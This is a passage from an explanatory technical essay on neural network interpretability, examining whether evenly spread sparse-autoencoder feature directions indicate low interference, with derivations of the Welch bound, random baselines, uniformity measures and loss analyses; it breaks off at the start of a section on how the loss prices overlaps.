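# Uniformity of feature directions as a proxy for low interference in neural networks

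## Features as directions and the uniformity assumption

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can follow. A network turns its input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that each property the network has learned to represent, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog, corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. They call these properties features. Networks appear to represent far more features than there are numbers in each list, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and measuring one feature also picks up traces of others. This overlap is called interference. One might expect training to push the directions apart until they are spread as evenly as possible. If it did, the evenness of the directions, which is easy to compute once they are known,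 could serve as a proxy for interference, which is much harder to measure.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes numbers called activations in stages called layers. The d activations at one layer form a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the model first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and each later layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Each layer computes its output from a linear projection of the stream.

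If the stream's whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave the same. The rotation preserves the angles between directions but changes the individual coordinates, so no single coordinate is special. The stream also has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that can add to it. One block of ordinary neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the stream has 2,304 dimensions.

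### What it means for a feature to be a direction

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

Here h is the activation vector, wᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The features may be complicated functions of the text, since only the map from feature values to the activation vector has to be linear. The standard illustration comes from older word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

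This remains a hypothesis about networks, and a feature is a hypothesis too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as guesses about the variables a model uses, unlike neurons and attention heads, which are parts of the architecture. Some findings do not fit the format well. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review representations of weekdays and months that form circles in a plane, but they add that a circle can also result from several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into one layer.

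### Interference

Suppose a later layer needs the value of feature i. The simplest way to get it is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. Since wᵢ has length one, this gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum running over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal, and the rest is cross-talk. Every other active feature contributes its value multiplied by its overlap with feature i, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Interference is the resulting error.

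The directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6. If feature 1 is present with strength 2 and feature 2 is absent, then h = (2, 0) and the reading for feature 2 is 1.2 instead of 0. If feature 2 is also present with strength 1, then h = (2.6, 0.8) and the two readings are 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1. With an overlap of 0.05, the false reading in the first case would be 0.1, which may be too small to affect a later layer much. But many small overlaps can add up. Fifty active features of strength 1, each overlapping with feature i by 0.02, shift its reading by 1 if all the overlaps have the same sign, but only by about 0.14 if the signs are random.

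In the two-feature case, a better reading of feature 1 is the dot product of h with (1, −0.75), which returns the feature exactly because that vector is perpendicular to w₂. This works only because two directions fit into two dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so when the number of features N exceeds d, some pairs must overlap. No set of N linear readings can then remove all the cross-talk, because the table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature has rank at most d, while a table with no cross-talk, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank N.

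Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than dimensions in this way. Superposition can be useful because most features are absent from most inputs. Feature j causes cross-talk only when it is active, and a nonlinear step such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove much of the cross-talk that remains. High-dimensional spaces also have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, although geometry sets limits on their overlap.

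### How a sparse autoencoder estimates the directions

Nobody hands the researcher the vectors wᵢ. The usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network whose task is to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a large public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and theirs work as follows. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero:

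a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The entries of a are the SAE's latents, and there are many more of them than h has dimensions. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Lieberum and colleagues rescale these columns to length one after every training step. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₀,

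where the first term is the reconstruction error, ‖a‖₀ counts the non-zero latents, and λ sets the price of each one. Without the penalty the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents. With it, the SAE has to find directions of which a handful suffices for any given input, and the hope is that these are the directions the model itself uses. The decoder columns, or decoder directions, then serve as estimates of the feature directions.

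Researchers choose the number of latents, or dictionary size, so it doesn't indicate how many features the model has. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 to about a million latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In their dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. These latents still have decoder directions, which are included in any calculation over the whole dictionary unless someone removes them.

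### Walker's assumption

The ideal test of an SAE would compare its decoder directions with the model's true feature directions, but no list of true directions exists for a language model. Lieberum and colleagues report that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and Templeton and colleagues, lacking a gold standard, used the training loss as a useful proxy. SAE quality is easier to judge for networks trained on chess or Othello, because a person knows which facts about the board ought to matter.

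Thomas Walker, a researcher at Rice University, aimed to fill this gap in the blog post *Feature Geometry*. He proposed taking the idea of features as directions to its extreme. He reasoned that if the basic units of a model's computation are features stored as directions, then "a sufficiently trained model should uniformly distribute these directions ...", because that would minimise the interference between them. (The latent space is the space of activations at a given layer.) Given that premise, an SAE whose decoder directions bunch together must have missed the model's real features, so the evenness of the directions can be used to score an SAE without knowing what the real features are.

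Even if the premise holds, directions drawn at random from the sphere would score well because they are spread about evenly, though they reflect nothing about the model. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A poor score could therefore count against a dictionary, but a good score would count in its favour only alongside some other measure.

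Walker raised three challenges of his own, all of them aimed at the premise:

- Pretraining optimises a model directly for predicting the next token, but later fine-tuning may skew its internal representations.
- The activation space has so many dimensions that spreading the directions equally may be difficult, or may take a very large amount of training.
- Large language models probably never reach the global minimum of their loss, so the even arrangement may stay out of reach however long training goes on.

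Of these challenges, the worry about dimension is the least troubling, since even random directions are close to evenly spread in a space of thousands of dimensions. All of the challenges concern whether a real model reaches an even arrangement. The claim that the loss would push it toward one is separate, and it needs more support than it gets. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect in very small networks, where the interference part of the loss becomes a variant of the Thomson problem of placing mutually repelling charges on a sphere. They assumed that all features are equally important, that a fixed number of them have directions of length one and the rest have length zero, that the biases are zero, and that only one feature is active at a time. They expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform.

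Walker conceded that the assumption might be unreasonable as it stood, and proposed a relative version. One can assume that a family of SAEs is about equally good at extracting features, and compare how evenly the directions are spread at different layers or in different models, rather than scoring SAEs against a perfectly even spread. Differences in evenness can then be attributed to the model. He applied this to the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained in similar ways, and found more clustering in the middle layers than near either end. The relative version does not require the model to reach any optimum, but it does require the SAEs to be of similar quality, because any difference in their quality between layers will look like a difference in the model. It also still requires evenness to track low interference if "more even" is to mean "better".

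Walker now also doubts that activation space is the right place to look for features. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that directions in that space don't account for how the rest of the network uses them. For example, two groups of inputs may separate cleanly along directions at one layer, but if a later layer maps both groups to the same output, the separation doesn't affect the result. They propose looking for directions in a different space, built from the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. If they are right, some of the directions whose spread researchers measure may not affect the network's performance, and interference between those directions would not harm it.

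### Even spread, near-orthogonality and isotropy

Three claims about geometry are often conflated in this literature, although none of them implies either of the others. The first, which Walker makes, is that feature directions are spread evenly over the sphere. The second is that feature directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning that every pair meets at close to a right angle. The third, called isotropy, is that activation vectors point evenly in all directions.

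Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another are as evenly spread as possible, yet each pair has an overlap of −0.5, far from the zero overlap of directions at right angles. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that an even spread does not guarantee that the features can be recovered. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the recovery is perfect. But if all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no method of reading h can tell these two cases apart.

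Directions can just as easily be nearly orthogonal without being evenly spread. If 16,384 random directions are drawn from only half of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap rises from about 0.02 to about 0.03. Nearly every pair is still close to a right angle, but half of the dimensions are unused. Walker's assumption is much stronger than the superposition hypothesis, which, as Elhage et al. and Templeton et al. state it, requires only almost-orthogonal directions.

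The uniformity assumption also leaves little room for the possibility that the arrangement of directions carries meaning. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points to the weekday circle, where the days appear in order. If only low overlap mattered, any nearly orthogonal arrangement would serve the model equally well, and the order would be an accident. The essay's evidence is modest, mostly a few circles and the visible structure in two-dimensional maps of SAE directions. But if models do store relations between concepts in the angles between their directions, a perfectly even spread would erase useful information.

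Isotropy is a property of the sums h, not of the directions wᵢ that go into them, so it depends on how often and how strongly each feature is active. If four feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle, but one feature is active on nine inputs out of ten while the others are rare, nearly all the activation vectors will point the same way. Conversely, activations can have equal variance along two perpendicular axes even when the feature directions are badly bunched. This happens when ten independent features, each with variance 1, lie along one axis and a single feature with variance 10 lies along the other.

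Researchers disagree on how to measure isotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) took the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone in almost all layers. *IsoScore* (2021) objects that isotropy depends only on how variance is distributed over the dimensions, not on the mean, whereas subtracting the mean can greatly change the average cosine. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports both quantities. Researchers also dispute whether isotropy is desirable, as *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) recounts, because a fully isotropic space does not always suit representations that form clusters.

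Papers on SAEs now apply this vocabulary to feature directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) calls the cloud of SAE feature directions "not isotropic", and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds the decoder directions of GPT-2 SAEs anisotropic and describes this as consistent with the earlier work on narrow cones. The two findings may well be connected, but the earlier work concerns activation vectors rather than feature directions, so how evenly activations are spread is not evidence for or against Walker's assumption.

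## How evenly directions can be spread in a high-dimensional space

Part of Walker's worry about high dimension is a question of geometry that one can settle without a neural network. For dictionaries of the size Walker studied, the lowest overlap that N unit vectors in d dimensions can have is close to the overlap of N unit vectors picked at random.

### The least possible overlap

If the N directions are the columns of a matrix W with d rows, the Gram matrix G = WᵀW is the N × N table of their overlaps. The entry in row i and column j is wᵢ · wⱼ, and every diagonal entry is 1. The total squared overlap is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, so positive and negative overlaps can't cancel. Shi and colleagues show that this total equals the expected squared error from interference, summed over all features, if the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one and the network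 reads each feature by a dot product with its own direction. The equality is only approximate for features that are never negative, because their mean isn't zero.

The total cannot fall below a fixed value when N exceeds d. The proof takes four steps:

1. The eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is N.
2. W has only d rows, so G has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d.
3. The squares of all the entries of G add up to Σλₖ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σλₖ)² ≤ d Σλₖ², so Σλₖ² is at least N²/d.
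4. The diagonal contributes N to that sum of squares. Subtracting it leaves

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ N²/d − N = N(N − d)/d.

The two sides are equal exactly when all d eigenvalues equal N/d. Then WWᵀ = (N/d)I, so the squared projections (wᵢ · u)² add up to N/d for every unit vector u. Mathematicians call a set of vectors wᵢ with this property a tight frame.

The individual overlaps in a tight frame can differ a good deal. For example, five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame in the plane. Each direction has an overlap of 0.309 with the two directions at 72° to it and −0.809 with the two at 144°. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5, which matches the formula's value of 5 × 3/2.

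Dividing the minimum total by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs gives the least possible mean squared overlap, (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). Since the largest of a set of numbers is never smaller than their root mean square, at least one pair must satisfy

|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. A set of directions meets it only if the set is a tight frame and all its overlaps have the same size. The pentagon's overlaps differ in size, and the largest is 0.809, above the bound of 0.612. Three directions at 120° meet the bound, and so do the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, where every overlap is ±0.447.

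Such arrangements are rare. None exists when N exceeds d(d + 1)/2, because the N matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ would have to be linearly independent, and the space of symmetric d × d matrices has only d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. Below that limit, they exist only for certain pairs of N and d. The dictionaries Walker used for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, and no arrangement of that size meets the Welch bound exactly. If one did, dividing the off-diagonal part of G by the common size of the overlaps would give a matrix of zeros and ±1s with only two distinct eigenvalues, one occurring 2,304 times and the other 14,080 times. Irrational eigenvalues of an integer matrix come in groups that occur equally often, so both eigenvalues would have to be integers. But one of them would be minus the reciprocal of the Welch bound, which is about −51.8. Tight frames of that size do exist, but their overlaps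 are unequal.

### What random directions achieve

Let u be a fixed direction and v a direction drawn uniformly from the sphere. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the overlap of u and v is the first coordinate of v. That coordinate's distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal means by symmetry, so each has mean 1/d. The overlap therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/d. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024), an informal set of notes, gets the same result by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. The notes do not establish how much better learned directions do than random ones.

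For squared overlap, the two formulas put a limit on the improvement. The best possible mean squared overlap divided by the random one is

[(N − d)/(d(N − 1))] ÷ (1/d) = (N − d)/(N − 1),

or roughly 1 − d/N. For 2,304 dimensions the typical random overlap, measured as a root mean square, is 1/√2304 = 1/48, or 0.0208. The best possible arrangement of 16,384 directions has 0.0193. In angles, a typical random pair misses a right angle by about 1.19°, and a typical pair in the best arrangement by about 1.11°.

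| Directions N | Dimensions d | Random (root mean square) | Best possible (root mean square) | Ratio of mean squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,608 | 2,304 | 0.0208 | 0.0147 | 0.500 |
| 16,384 | 3,584 | 0.0167 | 0.0148 | 0.781 |
| 16,384 | 2,304 | 0.0208 | 0.0193 | 0.859 |
| 1,048,576 | 2,304 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.998 |

The row with 3,584 dimensions corresponds to Gemma 2 9B, the larger model in Walker's comparison. The best arrangement of directions for this model has a mean squared overlap 22% lower than a random arrangement, compared with 14% lower for the smaller model. With a million directions in 2,304 dimensions, the possible reduction is only 0.2%, and it approaches zero as the number of directions per dimension, N/d, grows.

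The mean squared overlap of 16,384 random directions typically differs from 1/d by only about one part in 8,000, because the directions form about 134 million pairs whose squared overlaps are uncorrelated. If a learned dictionary has a mean squared overlap even 1% above 1/d, chance is not a plausible explanation.

### The largest overlap among random directions

An average can hide a few pairs that lie very close together, so it helps to know how large the largest overlaps of random directions are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions, give an exact answer for one direction at a time. The squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution. If F_d is its cumulative distribution function, then the probability that a given direction overlaps none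 of the other N − 1 by more than x is

P(largest |overlap| ≤ x) = [F_d(x²)]^(N−1).

ρ_mm is the average, over all directions, of each direction's largest overlap with any other. It is smaller than the single largest overlap in the set. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, ρ_mm is about 0.086, while the closest of the 134 million pairs has an overlap of about 0.12. Edmonds proves a looser bound that covers every pair at once. With probability at least one half, no overlap among N random directions in d dimensions exceeds √(4 ln N / d), which is 0.13 here. By the same formula, if overlaps of up to 0.2 are acceptable, random choice can place about ten billion directions in 2,304 dimensions.

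The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a ρ_mm of about 0.15 for it, which agrees with the exact formula. Their approximation, √(ln N / d), gives only 0.112 because it is missing a factor of two under the root. The corrected version, √(2 ln N / d), gives 0.159. Their main observation about scale still holds after the correction, since the number of features enters only through its logarithm. Even ten trillion random directions have a ρ_mm below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions.

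Careful placement can cut the largest overlaps by a factor of four even where it barely changes the average. They therefore go too far in saying that optimally placed directions achieve essentially the same ρ_mm as random ones whenever N is far below 2^d. In 1,024 dimensions, the rescaled rows of a Hadamard matrix form an orthonormal basis in which every coordinate of every vector is ±1/32. Any vector from this basis overlaps any vector from the standard basis by exactly 1/32 in size. Kerdock codes, from coding theory, extend this to as many as 513 bases in the same space. Sixteen of them supply 16,384 directions whose largest overlap is 0.031, while the same number of random directions has a ρ_mm of about 0.13. Nothing in the benchmark suggests that gradient descent finds so regular an arrangement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran 100 steps of gradient descent to push their random directions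 apart, but they minimised the total squared overlap, which can fall by less than 5% at the benchmark's size.

### Whether high dimension makes evenness hard to reach

If a model has many more features than dimensions, Walker's second challenge largely disappears, because random directions are already close to the lowest possible mean squared overlap and a network's weights normally start out random. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the vectors that an image classifier's last layer uses to represent its classes. They point out that the standard practice of drawing these vectors from a zero-mean normal distribution spreads them uniformly over the sphere. In networks with 100 classes and 64 or 128 dimensions, they found that the vectors were close to their most even arrangement at the start of training, and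 they note that the effect is clearer in higher dimensions. They also propose keeping the class vectors fixed at their random starting points and training only the rest of the network.

Those are weight vectors with a known role, and an untrained language model has no learned features to measure. But the directions along which its neurons write into the residual stream are also random, so a model that builds its features from them starts with an almost even arrangement. It only has to avoid bunching them together to keep the arrangement almost even. This is easier in high dimensions, because random overlaps shrink as 1/√d. Walker's worry would be stronger if models had barely more features than dimensions. With N = 1.1d, the best arrangement has only 9% of the mean squared overlap of a random one, and training would have to change the directions substantially to reach it.

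Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already spread almost evenly, so an even spread is poor evidence that training arranged the feature directions. Only a departure from this random baseline is informative. Overlaps clearly larger than the baseline show clustering, while clearly smaller ones would show that something had pushed the directions apart.

The second result would be hard to observe in practice with an SAE. Suppose a model had a million features arranged in a perfect tight frame in 2,304 dimensions, and an SAE recovered a random 16,384 of them without error. On average, the sample would have the same mean squared overlap as the whole set, which is 0.2% below the random baseline rather than 14%. Small errors in the SAE's directions could easily hide a difference of that size. The 14% figure is the limit for a set of exactly 16,384 directions, so it is relevant to the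 model only if the model has about that many features.

### Ways to measure evenness

Everything so far concerns overlaps, but "evenly spread" is a statement about the whole arrangement. Taken literally, it can't hold for any realistic number of features. Sixteen thousand points don't come close to filling a sphere in 2,304 dimensions: a new direction drawn at random typically lies about 85° from the nearest of them. What researchers actually compute is some summary of the pairwise angles, and the summaries in common use differ in what they reward:

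- Mean squared overlap is the average of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs. The frame potential adds up the same squares and includes each vector's overlap with itself, so for a given N the two always agree on which of two sets is better.
- Largest overlap is the greatest |wᵢ · wⱼ| in the set, and ρ_mm is the average of each direction's own largest.
- Share beyond a threshold is the fraction of pairs with |wᵢ · wⱼ| above some cut-off. Walker used 0.1 in *Feature Geometry*, which random directions in 2,304 dimensions exceed in about 1.5 pairs per million; a fixed cut-off is harder to exceed in a wider space.
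- Hyperspherical energy is Σ_{i≠j} ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖^(−s) for some s > 0, as if the directions were charges repelling one another.
- Gaussian potential is the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²) for some t > 0.

The last two use distances, but for unit vectors ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = 2 − 2wᵢ · wⱼ, so they also depend only on the overlaps. Lower values of both mean a more even spread.

*Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the energy as a penalty to keep a network's weight vectors from duplicating one another. On an ordinary sphere, s = 1 gives the Thomson problem. As s grows, the closest pairs dominate the sum, and in the limit only the closest pair counts, which gives the Tammes problem of packing equal circles on a sphere. As N grows, the arrangements of lowest energy approach the uniform distribution, but the lowest energy for a particular N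 is usually unknown. Liu, Lin and colleagues describe the Thomson problem as NP-hard, and Liu, Yu and colleagues list only a few cases with a simple answer, such as the regular simplex for up to d + 1 directions. Mean squared overlap is more practical because simple formulas give both its value for random directions and its minimum.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed the Gaussian potential to measure how evenly a network spreads its output vectors, one for each image or sentence, rather than its feature directions. They prove that the uniform distribution is the only one on the sphere that minimises the average potential. They also explain why simpler measures fail. For example, the average overlap is lowest whenever the vectors add up to zero, even if half of them are at one point and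 half at the opposite point.

The measures also conflict when a set contains opposite directions. The d axes of a space and their opposites form a set of 2d directions with the lowest possible hyperspherical energy for its size, as Liu, Yu and colleagues report. The set is also a tight frame, so its mean squared overlap is minimal. Yet its largest absolute overlap is 1, the worst possible. Liu, Lin and colleagues regard opposite vectors in a hidden layer as redundant, and their half-space version of the energy adds a virtual opposite for every vector before computing the distances. Whether an opposite pair of feature directions is harmful depends on how the network reads them and what its loss penalises.

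### Why mean squared overlap can't certify an even spread

A set of N directions in d dimensions can have the lowest possible mean squared overlap even when many of the directions are identical. One example repeats each vector of an orthonormal basis (d directions at right angles to one another) N/d times. Each direction then has N/d − 1 exact copies, with overlap 1, and is perpendicular to all the others. The total squared overlap is N(N/d − 1) = N(N − d)/d, which is exactly the minimum and lower than that of a random spread. Yet this set is about as bunched as one that uses every dimension equally can be, and features that share a direction can't be told apart.

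The proof of the bound shows that the total squared overlap depends only on the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which measure how much of the set's squared length falls along each axis. Minimising this total makes the set use all dimensions equally, but the directions can still gather at a few points if those points are balanced. Mean squared overlap will therefore reveal a dictionary that underuses half of its dimensions, but may miss one made of tight, well-balanced clusters.

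Numerical minimisation gives a similar result. Liu, Lin and colleagues placed ten vectors at random on a sphere in three dimensions and moved them by gradient descent. Minimising hyperspherical energy spread the vectors out. Minimising ‖WᵀW − I‖, a common penalty that for unit vectors equals the square root of the total squared overlap, tended to leave them closer together. The researchers note that this is most noticeable when there are more vectors than dimensions.

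How well the other measures detect the problem depends on whether the copies are exact, and they seldom will be in a learned dictionary. The table compares three sets of directions in 2,304 dimensions. Each set has 16,128 directions so that exactly seven copies of the basis fit. In the last column, each copy is tilted at random so that two copies of the same basis vector overlap by about 0.9.

| Measure | Random directions | Basis repeated exactly | Basis repeated with tilted copies |
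|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap | 0.000434 | 0.000372 | 0.000384 |
| Largest overlap | 0.12 | 1 | about 0.9 |
| ρ_mm | 0.086 | 1 | about 0.9 |
| Pairs beyond ±0.1, per million | 1.5 | 372 | 372 |
| Hyperspherical energy per pair, s = 1 | 0.7072 | infinite | 0.7077 |
| Gaussian potential, t = 2 | −3.997 | −3.980 | −3.986 |

Both clustered sets rank ahead of the random one on mean squared overlap. The largest overlap distinguishes them from the random set, but a single duplicated pair in an otherwise even set would produce the same value. The average ρ_mm and the share beyond a threshold both separate the clustered sets from the random one by a wide margin, and they also show how widespread the clustering is.

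The energy is infinite for exact copies but rises by less than a tenth of a percent for tilted copies, because only six of each direction's 16,127 partners are close to it, too few to change the total much. The Gaussian potential at t = 2, a setting Wang and Isola use in their illustrations, has the same weakness. When nearly all overlaps are tiny, exp(2t wᵢ · wⱼ) is almost exactly 1 + 2t wᵢ · wⱼ + 2t²(wᵢ · wⱼ)², so the measure largely reduces to the mean overlap and the mean squared overlap. A larger t gives close pairs more weight. At t = 10 the three sets score about −19.9, −7.9 and −9.9, which makes the clustering obvious.

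## When a network's loss rewards even spread

Interference increases a network's loss, but whether the loss favours evenly spread feature directions depends on how the network reads its features, how strong and how correlated the features are, and how steeply the loss penalises overlap.

### The error of a linear reading

A later layer can estimate feature i by taking the dot product of h with a readout vector vᵢ, which may or may not equal wᵢ. Let f be the vector of feature values and V the matrix whose columns are the readout vectors. Since h = Wf, the N estimates are VᵀWf, or Mf with M = VᵀW, and the errors are (M − I)f. If the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, the expected squared error summed over all features is

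R = tr((M − I) Σ (M − I)ᵀ).

Shi and colleagues derive their bounds on linear readouts from this formula. A tight frame minimises R if every feature direction has length one, the features are uncorrelated with the same variance σ², and the readout is tied to the feature directions (V = W). M is then the Gram matrix, so R is σ² times the total squared overlap. Even then, a repeated basis does as well as any other tight frame.

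If the variances differ, the error becomes Σ_{i≠j} σⱼ²(wᵢ · wⱼ)², so an overlap adds more error when the feature causing the cross-talk has higher variance. If features are correlated, the error also depends on the signs of the overlaps. Suppose features j and k have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and both overlap with feature i. If both overlaps equal a, the cross-talk in the reading of i has variance 3.8a². If one is a and the other −a, most of the cross-talk cancels and the variance is 0.2a², even though the total squared overlap is the same.

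The condition on length also matters when features are correlated. With a tied readout and directions of length one, the dot product already returns feature i at full strength, so any contribution from other features is error. If the directions are shorter, cross-talk from correlated features can supply part of the missing signal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) calls this effect constructive interference.

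### Separate readouts

A later layer in a transformer need not read a feature along the direction in which an earlier layer wrote it. SAEs also use separate directions for detecting a feature and writing it. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* treats the decoder direction as the better estimate of the feature's true direction, and the encoder direction as the best projection for detecting the feature given interference from other features.

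If training can choose V freely, the only constraint on M is that its rank is at most d. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the smallest possible error is then σ²(N − d). Any set of directions that spans the space achieves this minimum with V = (WWᵀ)⁻¹W, so the total error doesn't depend on how the directions are arranged.

Three features of variance 1 in a plane illustrate this. If they are 120° apart, the total error is 1.5 with a tied readout and 1 with the best separate readout, which is one third per feature. If two of them share a direction and the third is perpendicular, the total error with the tied readout rises to 2. With the best separate readout it stays at 1, but the perpendicular feature now has no error and the other two have one half each.

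For a tight frame, the best separate readout is the tied one multiplied by d/N, which reduces the error variance by a factor of N/d. With 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, that factor is about 7. The tied readout's error variance is about 6.1 times the variance of the features, much worse than always guessing zero. Rescaling lowers it to 0.86 times the variance of the features, barely better than guessing zero. Without a nonlinear step, readings of so many uncorrelated features are nearly useless however the feature directions are arranged.

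Noise brings back a reason to spread directions out. If the activations also contain noise of variance τ² along every axis, the smallest error a separate linear readout can reach is

σ²(N − d) + Σₖ σ²τ²/(σ²λₖ + τ²),

where λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which sum to N. An axis with a small λₖ carries little signal, and the noise swamps it. The sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which again means a tight frame.

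### Features of unequal variance

Even with a tied readout and no noise, an even spread stops being optimal once the features differ in variance. Suppose there are three uncorrelated features in a plane, each with a direction of length one. Features 1 and 2 have variance 1, and feature 3 has variance s, which is at most 1. Let c be the size of the overlap between w₁ and w₂. Each pair contributes its squared overlap times the sum of its two variances, so the cost is

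2c² + (1 + s)[(w₁ · w₃)² + (w₂ · w₃)²].

For a given c, the bracket has its smallest value, 1 − c, when w₃ bisects the wider angle between the lines of w₁ and w₂. The expression to minimize is then 2c² + (1 + s)(1 − c), and setting its derivative, 4c − (1 + s), to zero gives c = (1 + s)/4.

| Variance s of feature 3 | Best overlap c of features 1 and 2 | Overlap of feature 3 with each | Cost | Cost of even spacing | Cost if feature 3 is dropped |
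|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

With s = 1 the three lines are evenly spaced. As s falls, the two high-variance features move apart and more of the overlap involves feature 3. A feature that is 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest has variance p(1 − p), so s = 0.01 corresponds roughly to two features present on one token in 100 and a third on one in 10,000. Differences of this size are plausible in a language model.

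Because the loss weights errors in reading feature 3 as heavily as errors in reading the others, the overlap c doesn't fall to zero. If a loss instead gives errors in reading feature 3 a weight t, the best value of c is (s + t)/4. With s and t both at 0.01, features 1 and 2 are almost perpendicular and feature 3 sits between them, with an overlap of about 0.7 with each.

All of these arrangements assume directions of length one. If training can also choose the lengths, it can shrink w₃ to zero and make w₁ and w₂ perpendicular, which leaves only a loss of s from never representing feature 3. With s = 0.01, this is about one ninetieth of the lowest loss possible with all three directions at length one. With s = 1, dropping a feature reduces the loss from 1.5 to 1, but so does keeping all three directions evenly spaced and shortening them to a squared length of 2/3. For a tied linear readout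 with free lengths, Prieto and colleagues cite the standard result that the best solution keeps the d highest-variance principal components of the feature values. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favours short vectors. Prieto and colleagues point out that N directions of length one have a total squared length of N, while the principal-component solution needs only d.

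### How the loss prices each overlap

In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, features often split into small groups, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others. In *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (2022), Adam Jermyn asked why this would give a lower loss than spreading all the features through the whole space.

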